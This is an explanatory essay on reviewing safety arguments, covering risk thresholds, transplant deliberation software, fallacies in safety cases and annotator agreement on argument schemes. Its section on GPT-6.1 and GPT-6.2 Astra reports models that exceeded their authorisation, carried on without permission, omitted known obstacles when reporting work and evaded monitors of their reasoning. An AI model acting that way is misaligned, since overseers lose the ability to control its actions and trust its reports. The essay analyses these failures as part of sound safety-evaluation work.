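Suppose an extra flow sensor would cost £500,000 for all the pumps together and prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over their working life. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure common in British practice, the sensor is worth £200,000 and costs 2.5 times as much. The developer may leave it out if a cost more than twice the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate, but must fit it if the threshold is ten times the benefit. Tests can improve the estimate of 0.1 deaths, but they can't determine the value of preventing a death or where to set the threshold.

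Other rules depend on other judgements. A French rule for railways requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, which assumes that the old system was good enough. A reviewer should find out which rule a developer is using and treat it as a premise that can be questioned like any other. If the top claim in a GSN diagram is "the pump is acceptably safe", the rule belongs in a context box beside it.

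Under a fixed threshold, decision-makers classify a model instead of weighing its risks and benefits. The argument "No model that fails test T may be released; this model failed test T; therefore we may not release it" does not mention benefits, because whoever set the threshold already weighed them, or should have. A threshold need not trigger a ban. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI strengthened its protections in response before releasing the model.

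A threshold set in advance is harder to relax when a launch date is close, but a model whose true failure rate is above the threshold can still pass by chance. Suppose a developer releases a model only if it exceeds its authority in no more than 4 of 400 tests, or 1 per cent. A model that exceeds its authority 2 per cent of the time still has about a one in ten chance of passing. If the developer tries five such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent, so a reviewer should ask how many versions failed before this one.

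### Should benefits stay out of the safety case?

Many safety engineers would object to including benefits in the argument. The company that wants to sell a product usually estimates its benefits, and a large enough estimate could excuse almost any risk. The people who benefit may also not be the ones at risk. A patient who benefits from a medical pump also bears its risks, but people who never use an AI model can be harmed by a cyberattack that it makes possible. British nuclear regulation assesses benefits and safety separately. Ministers decide whether a new type of reactor brings enough benefit to justify the radiation, and a regulator examines whether a particular plant is safe.

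One reply is that safety cases already include costs and benefits. ALARP compares risk reduction with cost, and ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, lets a manufacturer argue that a device's medical benefits outweigh a risk that would otherwise be unacceptable. Leaving benefits out of the document also doesn't stop people from thinking about them. An engineer who knows that the hospital badly needs the pump may become more generous about what counts as "improbable", and no reviewer will see the reason.

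The best arrangement is probably the nuclear industry's, in which the safety case covers only harm and a separate decision argument uses its conclusion as a premise. This requires the safety case to state how large the risk is. A hospital can weigh two serious overdoses a year against 30 prevented episodes, but it can't make that comparison if it is told only that the system is "acceptably safe".

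### ProCLAIM and the discarded organs

The most developed application of these schemes to safety decisions is in transplant medicine, and it largely takes the benefit of a transplant as given. When a donor dies, a doctor at the donor's hospital judges whether each organ is fit to transplant. If the doctor rejects an organ, it may be lost even though a surgeon elsewhere could have used it safely. In *Using Arguing Agents to increase the Human Organ Pool for Transplantation*, Tolchinsky, Cortés and colleagues proposed that software agents argue about such cases so that hospitals discard fewer usable organs.

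The work grew into a general model called ProCLAIM, which Tolchinsky, Modgil, Atkinson and colleagues (2012) describe in *Deliberation dialogues for reasoning about safety critical actions*. The participants argue about whether a proposed action is safe. A program called the Mediator Agent shows them which moves they can make at each stage, rejects irrelevant arguments, and finally assesses whether the arguments it has accepted support the action.

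Schemes and critical questions determine which moves are open. Suppose somebody proposes transplanting a pair of lungs:

1. The proposal invites the question of whether anything about the donor makes the transplant dangerous. The donor's doctor answers that he smoked for many years.
2. That answer is itself an argument, from smoking to damaged lungs to a failed transplant, so it can be questioned in turn. The recipient's surgeon replies that tests found no lung disease.
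3. The donor's doctor can now challenge the tests, or raise a different danger such as an infection.
4. If there is an infection, the surgeon can propose treating the recipient with an antibiotic. This is a new action, and the others can ask about its side effects.

Unlike a fixed list of reasons to reject an organ, this procedure lets a doctor explain why a general rule does not apply to a particular donor. It also involves the recipient's surgeon, who may know of a treatment that the donor's doctor doesn't.

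The evaluation of ProCLAIM seems to have consisted of worked examples and prototype software. No trial appears to have compared transplant decisions made with and without it, so the claim that it would save organs remains a reasonable hope. Past records could not confirm the claim either, because hospitals know how transplanted organs turned out but not whether discarded organs would have worked.

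### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to do complicated work in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, with little human help. The stated reasons come mainly from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission.

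The decision fits the fuller scheme, though the goal and the value below are inferred from Jain's remarks:

- Circumstances: in tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes exceeded its authorisation, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor.
- Action: cancel the release and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, give the underlying model further training.
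- New circumstances: customers do without GPT-6.1 Astra.
- Goal: the models that customers use stay within their authorisation and report their work honestly.
- Value: safety, and presumably customers' trust.

Jain also said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". If OpenAI weighed the risks against the benefits, it might have released a more useful model with the same faults, whereas if it applied a fixed bar, usefulness made no difference. GPT-6.1 Astra did offer a benefit, as it was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to ease off when a task became difficult. The same persistence might make a model more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask.

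| Critical question | What is public | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Are the circumstances true? | Jain's description of the faults | How often they occurred, and how often OpenAI would have tolerated them |
| Would release have done harm? | The model's behaviour in tests | Whether the safeguards in ChatGPT and Codex would have contained the faults |
| Does cancelling the release achieve the goal? | The plan for further training | Whether OpenAI's own staff kept using the model |
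| Which values counted? | Persistence against staying authorised | How OpenAI weighed them, and whether a pending lawsuit and a Senate hearing played a part |
| Were there alternatives? | A cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol | Whether OpenAI considered a limited release to a few customers |

The question about internal use matters because cancelling a public launch protects customers but not the company's own systems. When preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had acknowledged that misaligned actions were a risk during internal development as well as after release.

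The first row would be easiest to fill in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers tests of whether a model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests would show how large the decline was.

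Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, reported on the alternative in the last row the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers who could get much of Astra's benefit from the cheaper Sol would lose less if OpenAI held Astra back, but OpenAI would need to show that Sol did not have the same faults.

On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better professional documents, coding and computer use at lower cost. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

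That fault resembles one of the two Jain cited for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have released GPT-6.2 anyway because the earlier model was much worse, because it relied on stronger safeguards (it says GPT-6.2's are its strongest yet), or because it accepted more risk in return for a more useful model. These explanations have very different implications for the next release, and outsiders can't tell which is right without GPT-6.1's scores.

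Even a direct comparison of scores would need care. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

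## Which fallacies in safety arguments are critical questions left unanswered?

A reviewer who doubts an argument for releasing a system, or a smaller step in its safety case, can check it against a list of known errors, called fallacies. Alternatively, the reviewer can treat it as an instance of a scheme, a pattern of argument that is often sound, and ask that scheme's critical questions. Yuan and Kelly prefer to ask questions, partly because developers can use schemes as templates while they write, whereas reviewers can look for fallacies only once an argument exists.

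Looking for fallacies and asking critical questions will often reveal the same fault, because many fallacies are careless uses of reasonable schemes. Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, matches schemes to twelve traditional fallacies, including false analogy, composition, and faulty appeals to experts and to ignorance.

### How a good pattern goes wrong

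Walton's explanation starts from mental shortcuts. The full scheme for expert opinion includes assumptions and exceptions that correspond to its six critical questions. People in a hurry use a shorter rule, which Walton calls a parascheme: an expert says A, so A is true. Because the parascheme has the same stated premises and conclusion, it is easy to mistake for the full scheme.

Walton distinguishes this from a false premise. If a developer calls the pump's hazard analyst an expert but she has no training, the argument has a false premise, though its reasoning may be fine. If she is a good electrical engineer and the developer relies on her word about infections, the developer has skipped an assumption about her field, and Walton would allow calling the argument a fallacy.

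A critical question that nobody has asked yet does not make an argument fallacious. Walton thinks it is worse to prevent people from asking, for example by replying "Well, you're not an expert". *Defeasible reasoning and informal fallacies* (Walton, 2011) lists three ways a reasonable presumptive argument turns into a fallacy: the arguer refuses to retract a claim when they should, treats the argument as immune to defeat, or wrongly shifts the burden of proof. A pump developer who answers a question about the hazard list with "name one that we missed" wrongly shifts the burden of proof, because it was the developer who claimed the list is complete.

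Some fallacies don't fit any argumentation scheme. Walton's examples include equivocation (using one word in two senses), begging the question, and red herrings (irrelevant points that distract from the issue).

Equivocation can occur in any scheme. If the pump's developer writes "the dose" both for what the program computes and for what the motor delivers, a reviewer could ask every question about testing without noticing that the two may differ.

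Circularity is hard to see in a single step because it depends on how people know the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses philosopher John Biro's example: all members of the committee went to Eton, Fortesque is a member, so Fortesque went to Eton. The argument is valid, but it begs the question if the only way to establish the first premise is to check every member, including Fortesque. It doesn't beg the question if the committee has a rule that admits only Etonians. Similarly, "all eight hazards are under control, so overdose is under control" proves nothing if somebody had to check overdose to establish the premise.

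### Three safety cases and 45 errors

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues collected eight public safety arguments for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) to find out which fallacies occur in real safety cases. They chose three that people could follow without expert knowledge of the field. Two came from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. One supported a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically, and the other was a preliminary study of a single safety case for all of the member states' airspace. The third was for a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay in Switzerland, which was supposed to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years.

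Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked the reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on which marks to keep:

| Kind of error | Aircraft spacing | Waste store | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Misleading or ambiguous language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
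| Hasty generalisation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Composition | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **29** | **2** | **14** | **45** |

The total overstates the variety of errors. All but one of the 16 cases of "wrong reasons" concerned a single inference that the document repeated, so counting it once leaves 31 errors. The reviewers also read only the GSN diagrams in the two Eurocontrol documents, nine pages and two pages long. Some of the missing evidence may have been in the surrounding text, in which case the fault lay in the diagram and not in the safety case. The two reviewers also often marked different things. In the aircraft spacing case, they had only four of the 29 errors in common, partly because one stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times.

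The composition errors are the most convincing because both reviewers found them independently. The whole-airspace study argued that the airspace is safe because each region is safe, but did not consider what happens when a controller hands over an aircraft to a colleague in the next region.

Greenwell and colleagues then built their taxonomy, mostly from five general lists of fallacies with between 32 and 107 entries each. They removed the fallacies they considered unlikely in a safety argument and merged near-duplicates, which left 33. They first tried sorting these by type of error, but a reviewer would have to recognise the error before looking it up. So they used eight groups based mainly on the kind of argument in which the error occurs, such as appeals to authority or arguments from statistics. A reviewer who sees statistics can turn to the mathematical fallacies and check for an unrepresentative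 sample, which is close to choosing an argumentation scheme and asking its critical questions.

Some of the exclusions look mistaken. The researchers left out formal fallacies because a machine can check purely deductive arguments, and most causal fallacies because safety arguments rarely try to establish causes. But every argument for a mitigation makes a causal claim, and such arguments can easily deny the antecedent, which is one of the excluded formal fallacies. The researchers also found four examples of hasty generalisation but dropped it because its definition was broad enough to cover most of the other fallacies.

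The taxonomy had little validation. An earlier report with the same title, by Greenwell, Holloway and Knight (2005), demonstrated a version of it on the three safety cases that had inspired it. This shows that the categories fit those cases, but not that they help anyone find errors in new ones. The 2006 paper announced controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would look for fallacious arguments with or without the taxonomy, but no results from them seem to have appeared.

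### Matching fallacies to questions

The table below matches some of the taxonomy's fallacies, and faulty analogy, to schemes and critical questions from Walton and from Yuan and Kelly.

| Fallacy | Scheme | Question left unanswered | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to improper authority | Expert opinion | Is the expert an expert in the field that the claim belongs to? | Yes |
| Faulty analogy | Analogy | Do the two cases differ in ways that weaken the argument? | Yes |
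| Argument from ignorance | Ignorance | How complete has the search been, and how complete does it need to be? | Yes |
| Unrepresentative sample | Validation testing | How accurately does the assumed pattern of use reflect real use? | Yes |
| Correlation implies causation | Correlation to cause | Could some third factor be causing both? | Yes |
| Composition | Functional decomposition | Do the parts interact hazardously? | Partly: a premise of the scheme, not one of its questions |
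| Omission of key evidence | Depends on the argument | Whichever question the missing evidence would have answered | Partly |
| Circular argument | None | None | **No** |
| Equivocation and ambiguity | None | None | **No** |
| Irrelevant premise | None | None | **No** |

Yuan and Kelly's template for functional decomposition requires developers to state that the functions do not interact hazardously, but a reviewer who relies only on the list of questions would not be prompted to check that claim.

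The fallacies that match no critical question seem to be the common ones. Wrong reasons, misleading language, red herrings and wrong conclusions are problems of irrelevance or ambiguity, and they make up 34 of the 45 errors that Greenwell and colleagues found. Even if the repeated inference is counted once, they make up 20 of 31.

Schemes can still help a reviewer find irrelevance before reaching the critical questions. In the aircraft spacing case, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four premises beneath it were only that somebody had specified some aspect of the training. A reviewer who tried to name the scheme that leads from "specified" to "valid" would not find one, and so would discover the fault. This works only if the reviewer is willing to conclude that no scheme fits, instead of choosing the nearest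 one.

### A program that looks for the missing premise

In 2016, Yuan and colleagues proposed that software could find some of these errors. A program that draws GSN diagrams can check that every branch ends in evidence, but it can't interpret the sentences in the boxes. Yuan and colleagues therefore rewrote the sentences in predicate logic, a notation in which a statement such as "system x is safe" becomes isSafe(x). They built their vocabulary by counting frequent terms in the whole-airspace study, one of the three documents that Greenwell and colleagues had reviewed.

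The program can then look for known patterns that lack a premise. For composition, slightly simplified, it would object to the first of these arguments and accept the second:

- isSafe(part 1) and isSafe(part 2), therefore isSafe(system)
- isSafe(part 1) and isSafe(part 2) and isNone(interaction between the parts), therefore isSafe(system)

To detect an improper authority, the program would look up the standard or expert in a database of fields. An entry for ASTM D1585 under "packaging" might have revealed the developer's mistake in citing that guide for all of the pump's tests. To detect a circular argument, the program would trace the chain of support and look for a claim that is used to support itself. This is an advantage over critical questions, which do not cover circularity. A program can also trace a chain that runs over forty pages without missing a step.

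But the program checks whether a premise is present, not whether it is true. Suppose the pump's motor draws so much current that the battery voltage drops, and the low voltage makes the blood sugar sensor read too high. The pump's control software then orders more insulin, and the motor runs again. The sensor, the software and the motor may all have passed their own tests. An engineer who hasn't thought of this sequence can add the "no interaction" premise in good faith, which removes the warning.

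Taken literally, the premise is also false of nearly every useful system. The pump's motor and program are supposed to interact, since the motor delivers what the program specifies. The premise in Yuan and Kelly's scheme, that there are no *hazardous* interactions, can be true, but somebody has to analyse the interactions to find out. A checking program could at least require evidence for that premise, but a person would still have to judge whether the evidence is any good.

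Yuan and colleagues added fallacy detection to DiaSAR, a tool in which a developer and a reviewer take turns defending and challenging a safety argument. Their paper describes the screens and the rules for taking turns, but doesn't report how many fallacies the program found or how often it raised a false alarm. They acknowledge that they did not evaluate the method adequately, and suggest running it on the safety cases that Greenwell and colleagues studied. The whole-airspace study would be an easy test, because the vocabulary came from it.

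Even a perfect version would cover only some of the 45 errors that Greenwell and colleagues found. Yuan and colleagues left wrong reasons, red herrings, wrong conclusions, hasty generalisation, ignorance and omitted evidence for later work, and these kinds account for 33 of the 45. In *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez address omitted evidence in arguments that a developer followed the process in a standard. That is a promising place to start, because when a standard lists the required documents, a program can compare the argument with that list.

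### When to name a fallacy and when to ask

A reviewer who writes "argument from ignorance" beside a claim without asking how thorough the search was may be dismissing the result of an excellent search. Critics of fallacy theory think that people often make such judgments too soon. Hundleby (2010), in *The Authority of the Fallacies Approach to Argument Evaluation*, objects that popular textbooks teach students to treat argument as a contest in which the goal is to defeat other arguments. Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy* goes further and recommends abandoning fallacy theory, arguing that good and bad arguments often have the same form and that there is nearly always a continuum between them.

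The point about form seems right, because "every part of the pump is sterile, so the pump is sterile" is a fairly good argument, but the same argument with "safe" in place of "sterile" is a bad one. Greenwell and colleagues ran into this problem when one reviewer marked a passage in the waste store's safety case as an argument from ignorance, and the two reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was sound. The entry on ignorance in Greenwell and colleagues' taxonomy exempts arguments that cite a sufficiently exhaustive search, so to apply the label correctly, a reviewer has to ask Walton's question first.

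So it makes sense to ask a question when the answer could rescue the argument, particularly if the developer knows something the reviewer doesn't, as is usually the case with expert opinion, analogy and testing. A question can also help the reviewer choose a repair. Greenwell and colleagues point out that an inference can look both irrelevant, which suggests deleting it, and insufficient, which suggests adding evidence. Asking the developer what the premise was meant to support may show which problem the inference has.

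Naming the fallacy is more useful than asking a critical question when no answer would help. If a claim is used to support itself, or "the dose" means two different things, the developer has to rewrite the argument, and more evidence won't fix it. Naming the fallacy is also better when a premise is irrelevant, because a developer who is asked about the premise may respond with more material on the same subject. It also helps a regulator who has to decide by a fixed date. If a developer has been asked three times how they searched for hazards and has replied each time that nobody has found any more, the regulator can reasonably call this an argument from ignorance and reject the claim.

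## Do reviewers agree on which scheme an inference follows?

Before reviewers can ask a scheme's critical questions, they have to decide which scheme the argument follows. This can be hard even for a single sentence. Suppose the pump's developer writes, "400 tests showed no overdose, so the dose limit holds." At least four labels fit:

| Label | The inference in that form | Questions it brings up | Doubt that is easy to miss |
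|---|---|---|---|
| Verification testing | Testing shows that the program meets its specification | How rigorous was the testing? Did the testers do it properly? | Whether the inputs resembled real use |
| Argument from sign | A clean test record is generally a sign of a working limit | How strong is that correlation? Would something else account for the record better? | Whether 400 tests are enough |
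| Argument from ignorance | If the program could order an overdose, the tests would have revealed it | How complete was the search? How complete does it need to be? | Whether the testers ran the released version |
| Argument from example | These 400 doses stayed below the limit, so all doses do | Are the tested doses typical? Did special circumstances keep them low? | Whether the testers would have noticed an overdose |

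All four labels are defensible because the developer has not written down the rule that connects the tests to the limit, and each label supplies a different one. Walton and Macagno (2016) describe the same difficulty when an argument from a real text seems to fit two schemes. In a safety review, the questions a developer has to answer may therefore depend on who is reviewing.

### Cohen's kappa

To measure the problem, researchers have several people, called annotators, label the same arguments independently. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading, because people who pick labels at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

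κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers sort 50 inferences into the four schemes above and agree on 40, or 80 per cent. Each uses "verification testing" for 40 per cent of the inferences and each of the other labels for 20 per cent. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 28 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

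Most researchers describe kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *LAMUS* (2026), a paper on legal arguments, reproduces the scale as "slight" agreement up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. These names are only a convention, and a "substantial" kappa may still be too low for a safety review.

### Election debates and essays

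The most encouraging result comes from *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020). Two annotators used 60 of Walton's schemes to classify the 505 inferences in the first televised debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016. Both annotators already knew the schemes, and they had a decision tree of yes/no questions. About a tenth of the inferences went to both annotators so their labels could be compared.

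The same two people also classified the debate with Jean Wagemans's Periodic Table of Arguments. Walton collected his schemes from arguments that people use, whereas Wagemans derives his types from three distinctions:

- A first-order argument connects two simple statements. In a second-order argument, the premise is about the conclusion as a whole, as in "We only use 10 per cent of our brain, because Einstein said so."
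- A predicate argument keeps the subject and changes what is said about it. A subject argument does the reverse.
- The conclusion and the premise can each be a statement of fact, value or policy, which gives nine combinations.

Together these make 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 types. The pump example shows how much the type can depend on wording. "The program enforces the limit, because it passed 400 tests" is a predicate argument, because both halves are about the program. "Doses in use stay below the limit, because doses in the tests did" is a subject argument. The first is close to Walton's argument from sign and the second to his argument from example.

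Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2016), in *Towards Feasible Guidelines for the Annotation of Argument Schemes*, tested less experienced people. Nine graduate students with no background in linguistics or argumentation read a set of guidelines and labelled 302 inferences in short persuasive essays, with three students on each essay. The researchers then improved the guidelines and repeated the test on the ten essays with the lowest agreement, using one expert and two non-experts, who had two hours of training.

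| Text | Labels available | Annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election debate | 60 Walton schemes, or none | Two people who knew the schemes | 0.72 |
| Election debate | 36 Periodic Table types, or none | The same two | 0.69 |
| 30 essays | Eight schemes, or no argument | Nine students, no formal training | 0.10 |
| The ten hardest essays, first attempt | The same | Students from the same group | −0.01 |
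| The ten hardest essays, second attempt | The same | One expert and two trained non-experts | 0.31 |

(The essay figures use a version of kappa for more than two annotators.)

Training and better guidelines probably helped, but the rise from −0.01 to 0.31 exaggerates their effect. Musi and colleagues had picked the ten essays because agreement on them was so poor, so a second attempt by any competent annotators was likely to show some improvement.

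Other studies report modest or mixed agreement. *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017) reports a kappa of 0.45 for a small set of argument patterns, even though the researchers counted similar patterns as the same. Visser and colleagues mention a study by Song and colleagues that used only three broad schemes and found agreement ranging from 0.36 to 0.85.

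If both annotators used Walton's labels about as often as the labels occur in the whole debate, they would have agreed by chance only about 7 per cent of the time. A kappa of 0.72 then means that they chose the same label for roughly 74 per cent of the 51 or 52 inferences they both labelled, and differed on about 13. With so few shared inferences, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.85, so the difference between 0.72 for Walton's list and 0.69 for the Periodic Table is no reason to prefer Walton's list.

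Kappa can also be low when people agree almost all the time. The annotators agreed on 98 per cent of their choices between first-order and second-order arguments, but kappa was 0.66. Nearly every argument in the debate was first-order, so two people choosing at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 94 per cent of the time. Kappa could be low for the same reason in a safety case where almost every inference rests on testing.

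### Classification by computer

A program would at least label inferences consistently. In *Classifying Arguments by Scheme*, Feng and Hirst (2011) made an early attempt with 393 arguments from sources such as newspapers and court cases. They gave the program the premises and conclusion already separated. For each of five schemes, it had to decide whether an argument followed that scheme or one of the other four, and guessing would have been right half the time.

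| Scheme | Arguments in the collection | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Practical reasoning | 53 | 90.8% |
| Argument from example | 149 | 90.6% |
| Argument from cause to effect | 106 | 70.4% |
| Argument from verbal classification | 41 | 63.2% |
| Argument from consequences | 44 | 62.9% |

Arguments that follow the two schemes with the best results often contain characteristic words. The program looked for phrases such as "for example" to identify one scheme and words such as "aim" and "objective" to identify the other. The developer's sentence about 400 tests contains no comparable cue. Some of the arguments in the collection were also labelled by only one person, so "accuracy" partly means agreement with that person's opinion.

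Choosing among many schemes at once is harder. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) cites a 2021 study in which BERT, an early language model, chose correctly among seven categories 27.5 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time.

Language models have improved a lot since then, but accuracy figures for individual schemes seem to be scarce for the models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers are already building on the labels. The debate system in *R-Debater* (2025) has a language model list every scheme it finds in a statement, with a short reason for each. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tests the moral reasoning of language models by asking them the critical questions that match the scheme they used. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing decisions by AI agents, scores an argument partly by the share of applicable critical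 questions that have answers. An argument with the wrong label could get full marks on that measure even if nobody asked the question that matters.

*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) gives some indirect evidence about what such programs are good at. A program trained to spot fallacies wrongly flagged 7 of 13 sound arguments that followed a scheme linked to a fallacy, but only 21 of 110 that followed no such scheme. The annotators had identified the scheme in six of the seven, and the program's label matched it in five of those. Thirteen arguments is a small sample, but the program seems to have recognised an argument's pattern much better than it judged whether the argument was sound. A reviewer might therefore let a program suggest a scheme, but should not let it answer the scheme's questions.

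### From debates to safety cases

None of these texts is a safety argument. Safety arguments should be easier to label in one respect, because they are written with care. The debate transcript is full of interruptions and half-finished thoughts, and in 73 cases the annotators could not tell whether an argument was a subject or a predicate argument. The boxes in a GSN diagram normally contain complete statements. But the diagram may leave out the rule behind an inference, which makes labelling harder because the reviewer has to guess the rule.

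The mix of schemes is also different. Of the 505 inferences in the debate, 52 were personal attacks, three were arguments from expert opinion and one was an argument from ignorance. Both annotators labelled a tenth of the inferences, and that sample may have contained no arguments from ignorance, so the kappa of 0.72 is almost no evidence of whether people can recognise one. The essay results are more worrying, because no two students agreed that a particular inference was an analogy or an appeal to authority, although individual students used both labels. Safety cases depend on analogy whenever a developer reuses a component, and on authority whenever a developer cites an expert.

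Engineers might do better than the students because they know the subject, or worse than the debate annotators because few of them have studied schemes. The two researchers who looked for fallacies in safety cases often marked different passages, but they were looking for faults rather than naming schemes. Measuring reviewers' agreement on schemes would take fairly little work. If two reviewers labelled 200 inferences from old safety cases and agreed about as often as the debate annotators did, the measured agreement would be accurate to within about 0.07 either way.

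### Does a wrong label matter?

One could reply that assigning the wrong scheme does little harm, because different schemes raise similar doubts. Suppose all 400 tests used a steady blood sugar level. A reviewer who asks whether the tested doses were typical will find this fault quickly, and one who asks how complete the search was will find it almost as quickly. Even a reviewer who only asks how rigorous the testing was has a fair chance of finding it.

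People and programs also tend to confuse closely related schemes. In the fallacy study, the one mismatch was an appeal to the scientific consensus on climate change, which the program classified as an appeal to the majority. That mistake would matter little in a review, because one of the questions about popular opinion in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) is whether the majority has reliable evidence or expertise, and a reviewer would want to know the same about the scientists.

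But the overlap is only partial. If the testers ran an old version of the pump's program, asking whether they tested properly may reveal it, while asking whether the doses were typical probably won't. The students most often confused causal arguments with arguments from an example or a part. These need quite different questions, since a causal argument may fail because of a third factor and an example may be unusual.

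The harm from mislabelling depends on how often reviewers choose the wrong scheme and how often that scheme's list lacks the question they needed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the wrong list lacks the question 40 per cent of the time. Reviewers who mislabel a quarter of inferences would miss the question for 10 per cent of all inferences, and those who mislabel 60 per cent would miss it for 24 per cent. This suggests that overlap between the lists is a good defence only when labelling is already fairly reliable.

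### Two labels, shorter lists and decision keys

The simplest remedy is to let a reviewer assign two schemes to an inference and ask the critical questions for both. Yuan and Kelly's ten schemes have 2.5 questions each on average, so a safety case with 200 inferences would need about 500 questions with one scheme per inference and about 1,000 with two. Asking all 25 questions about every inference would mean 5,000 questions, most of them irrelevant.

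Another remedy is a shorter list made for one field, such as the ten schemes that Nancy Green drew up for research articles on genetics. A short list is easier to learn, but merging schemes does not alone make labelling more reliable. When Musi and colleagues combined their eight schemes into three broad groups, the number of inferences on which all three students agreed rose from 30 to 77 out of 302, but kappa hardly changed because having fewer labels also made chance agreement more likely. Broad groups also make it harder to ask precise questions. Merging two schemes makes more sense when reviewers confuse them and their questions are also much the same.

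A decision key may help more. After the debate study, Visser and colleagues turned their decision tree into the Argument Scheme Key, modelled on the keys that biologists use to identify species. Lawrence, Visser and Reed (2019), in *An Online Annotation Assistant for Argument Schemes*, built it into a program and show how it classifies Clinton's argument that anyone too dangerous to fly is too dangerous to buy a gun:

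1. The argument does not depend on a source's opinion or character.
2. Its conclusion is about a course of action.
3. It relies on something other than the outcome of that action.
4. It compares the action with a similar or alternative one.
5. The comparison is direct, so the scheme is practical reasoning from analogy.

The kappa of 0.72 was measured with the earlier tree, and Lawrence and colleagues left for future work a test of how accurately experts and non-experts use the finished key. The key also covers only Walton's schemes, so reviewers could never use it to classify an inference as "verification testing".

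A key for safety arguments could be much shorter. Reviewers using it might check whether the argument relies on somebody's word, then whether it relies on the record of another system or an earlier version, and then whether it concludes that something is absent or will never happen. For the pump inference, the answers would be no, no and yes, which would lead to the questions about ignorance and those about testing. If each route ended in a set of questions instead of a single name, reviewers would not have to decide which of the four labels is right. The key would also need a route for inferences that follow no scheme, because Musi and colleagues found that their students tended to pick a scheme even when there was no argument to classify.

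## Can a list of critical questions be complete, and where do new questions come from?

Reviewers who agree on a scheme still depend on its list of questions, and may never raise a doubt that is missing from the list. A complete list could be one that has a question for every way the inference can fail, or one where anyone who gets satisfactory answers to all the questions can reasonably accept the conclusion. The second standard is easier to meet, because a reviewer can reasonably accept an argument that would fail only in some very unlikely way.

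Yuan and Kelly's scheme for formal verification meets neither standard. Its only question is whether the analysts did the verification properly. Yet in discussing the scheme, Yuan and Kelly also question whether the formal model represents the real system accurately enough. Suppose the analysts prove that the pump's computed dose never exceeds maxDose, but their model assumes that nothing else runs at the same time. In the real pump, an alarm routine might overwrite the dose just after the check, so the pump could deliver too much even if every line of the proof is right.

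This doubt counts against the scheme's own conclusion that the system conforms to its safety specification. Whether the specification sets maxDose at a safe level concerns the later step from conformity to safety. So a list can be complete only for a particular conclusion, and the reviewer has to question the next step separately.

Yuan and Kelly could reply that "properly" also covers the choice of model. But if questions can be that broad, the single question "Is anything wrong with this argument?" is a complete but useless list. A useful list needs specific questions, which are hard to write without leaving gaps.

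### Necessary but not sufficient

In 2001 Blair asked how to determine the correct number and kind of critical questions for a scheme. Until then, the lists had developed informally as aids for people learning to evaluate arguments. Blair himself had described the questions both as ones an arguer must answer appropriately if the argument is to be any good and as a checklist of the usual exceptions.

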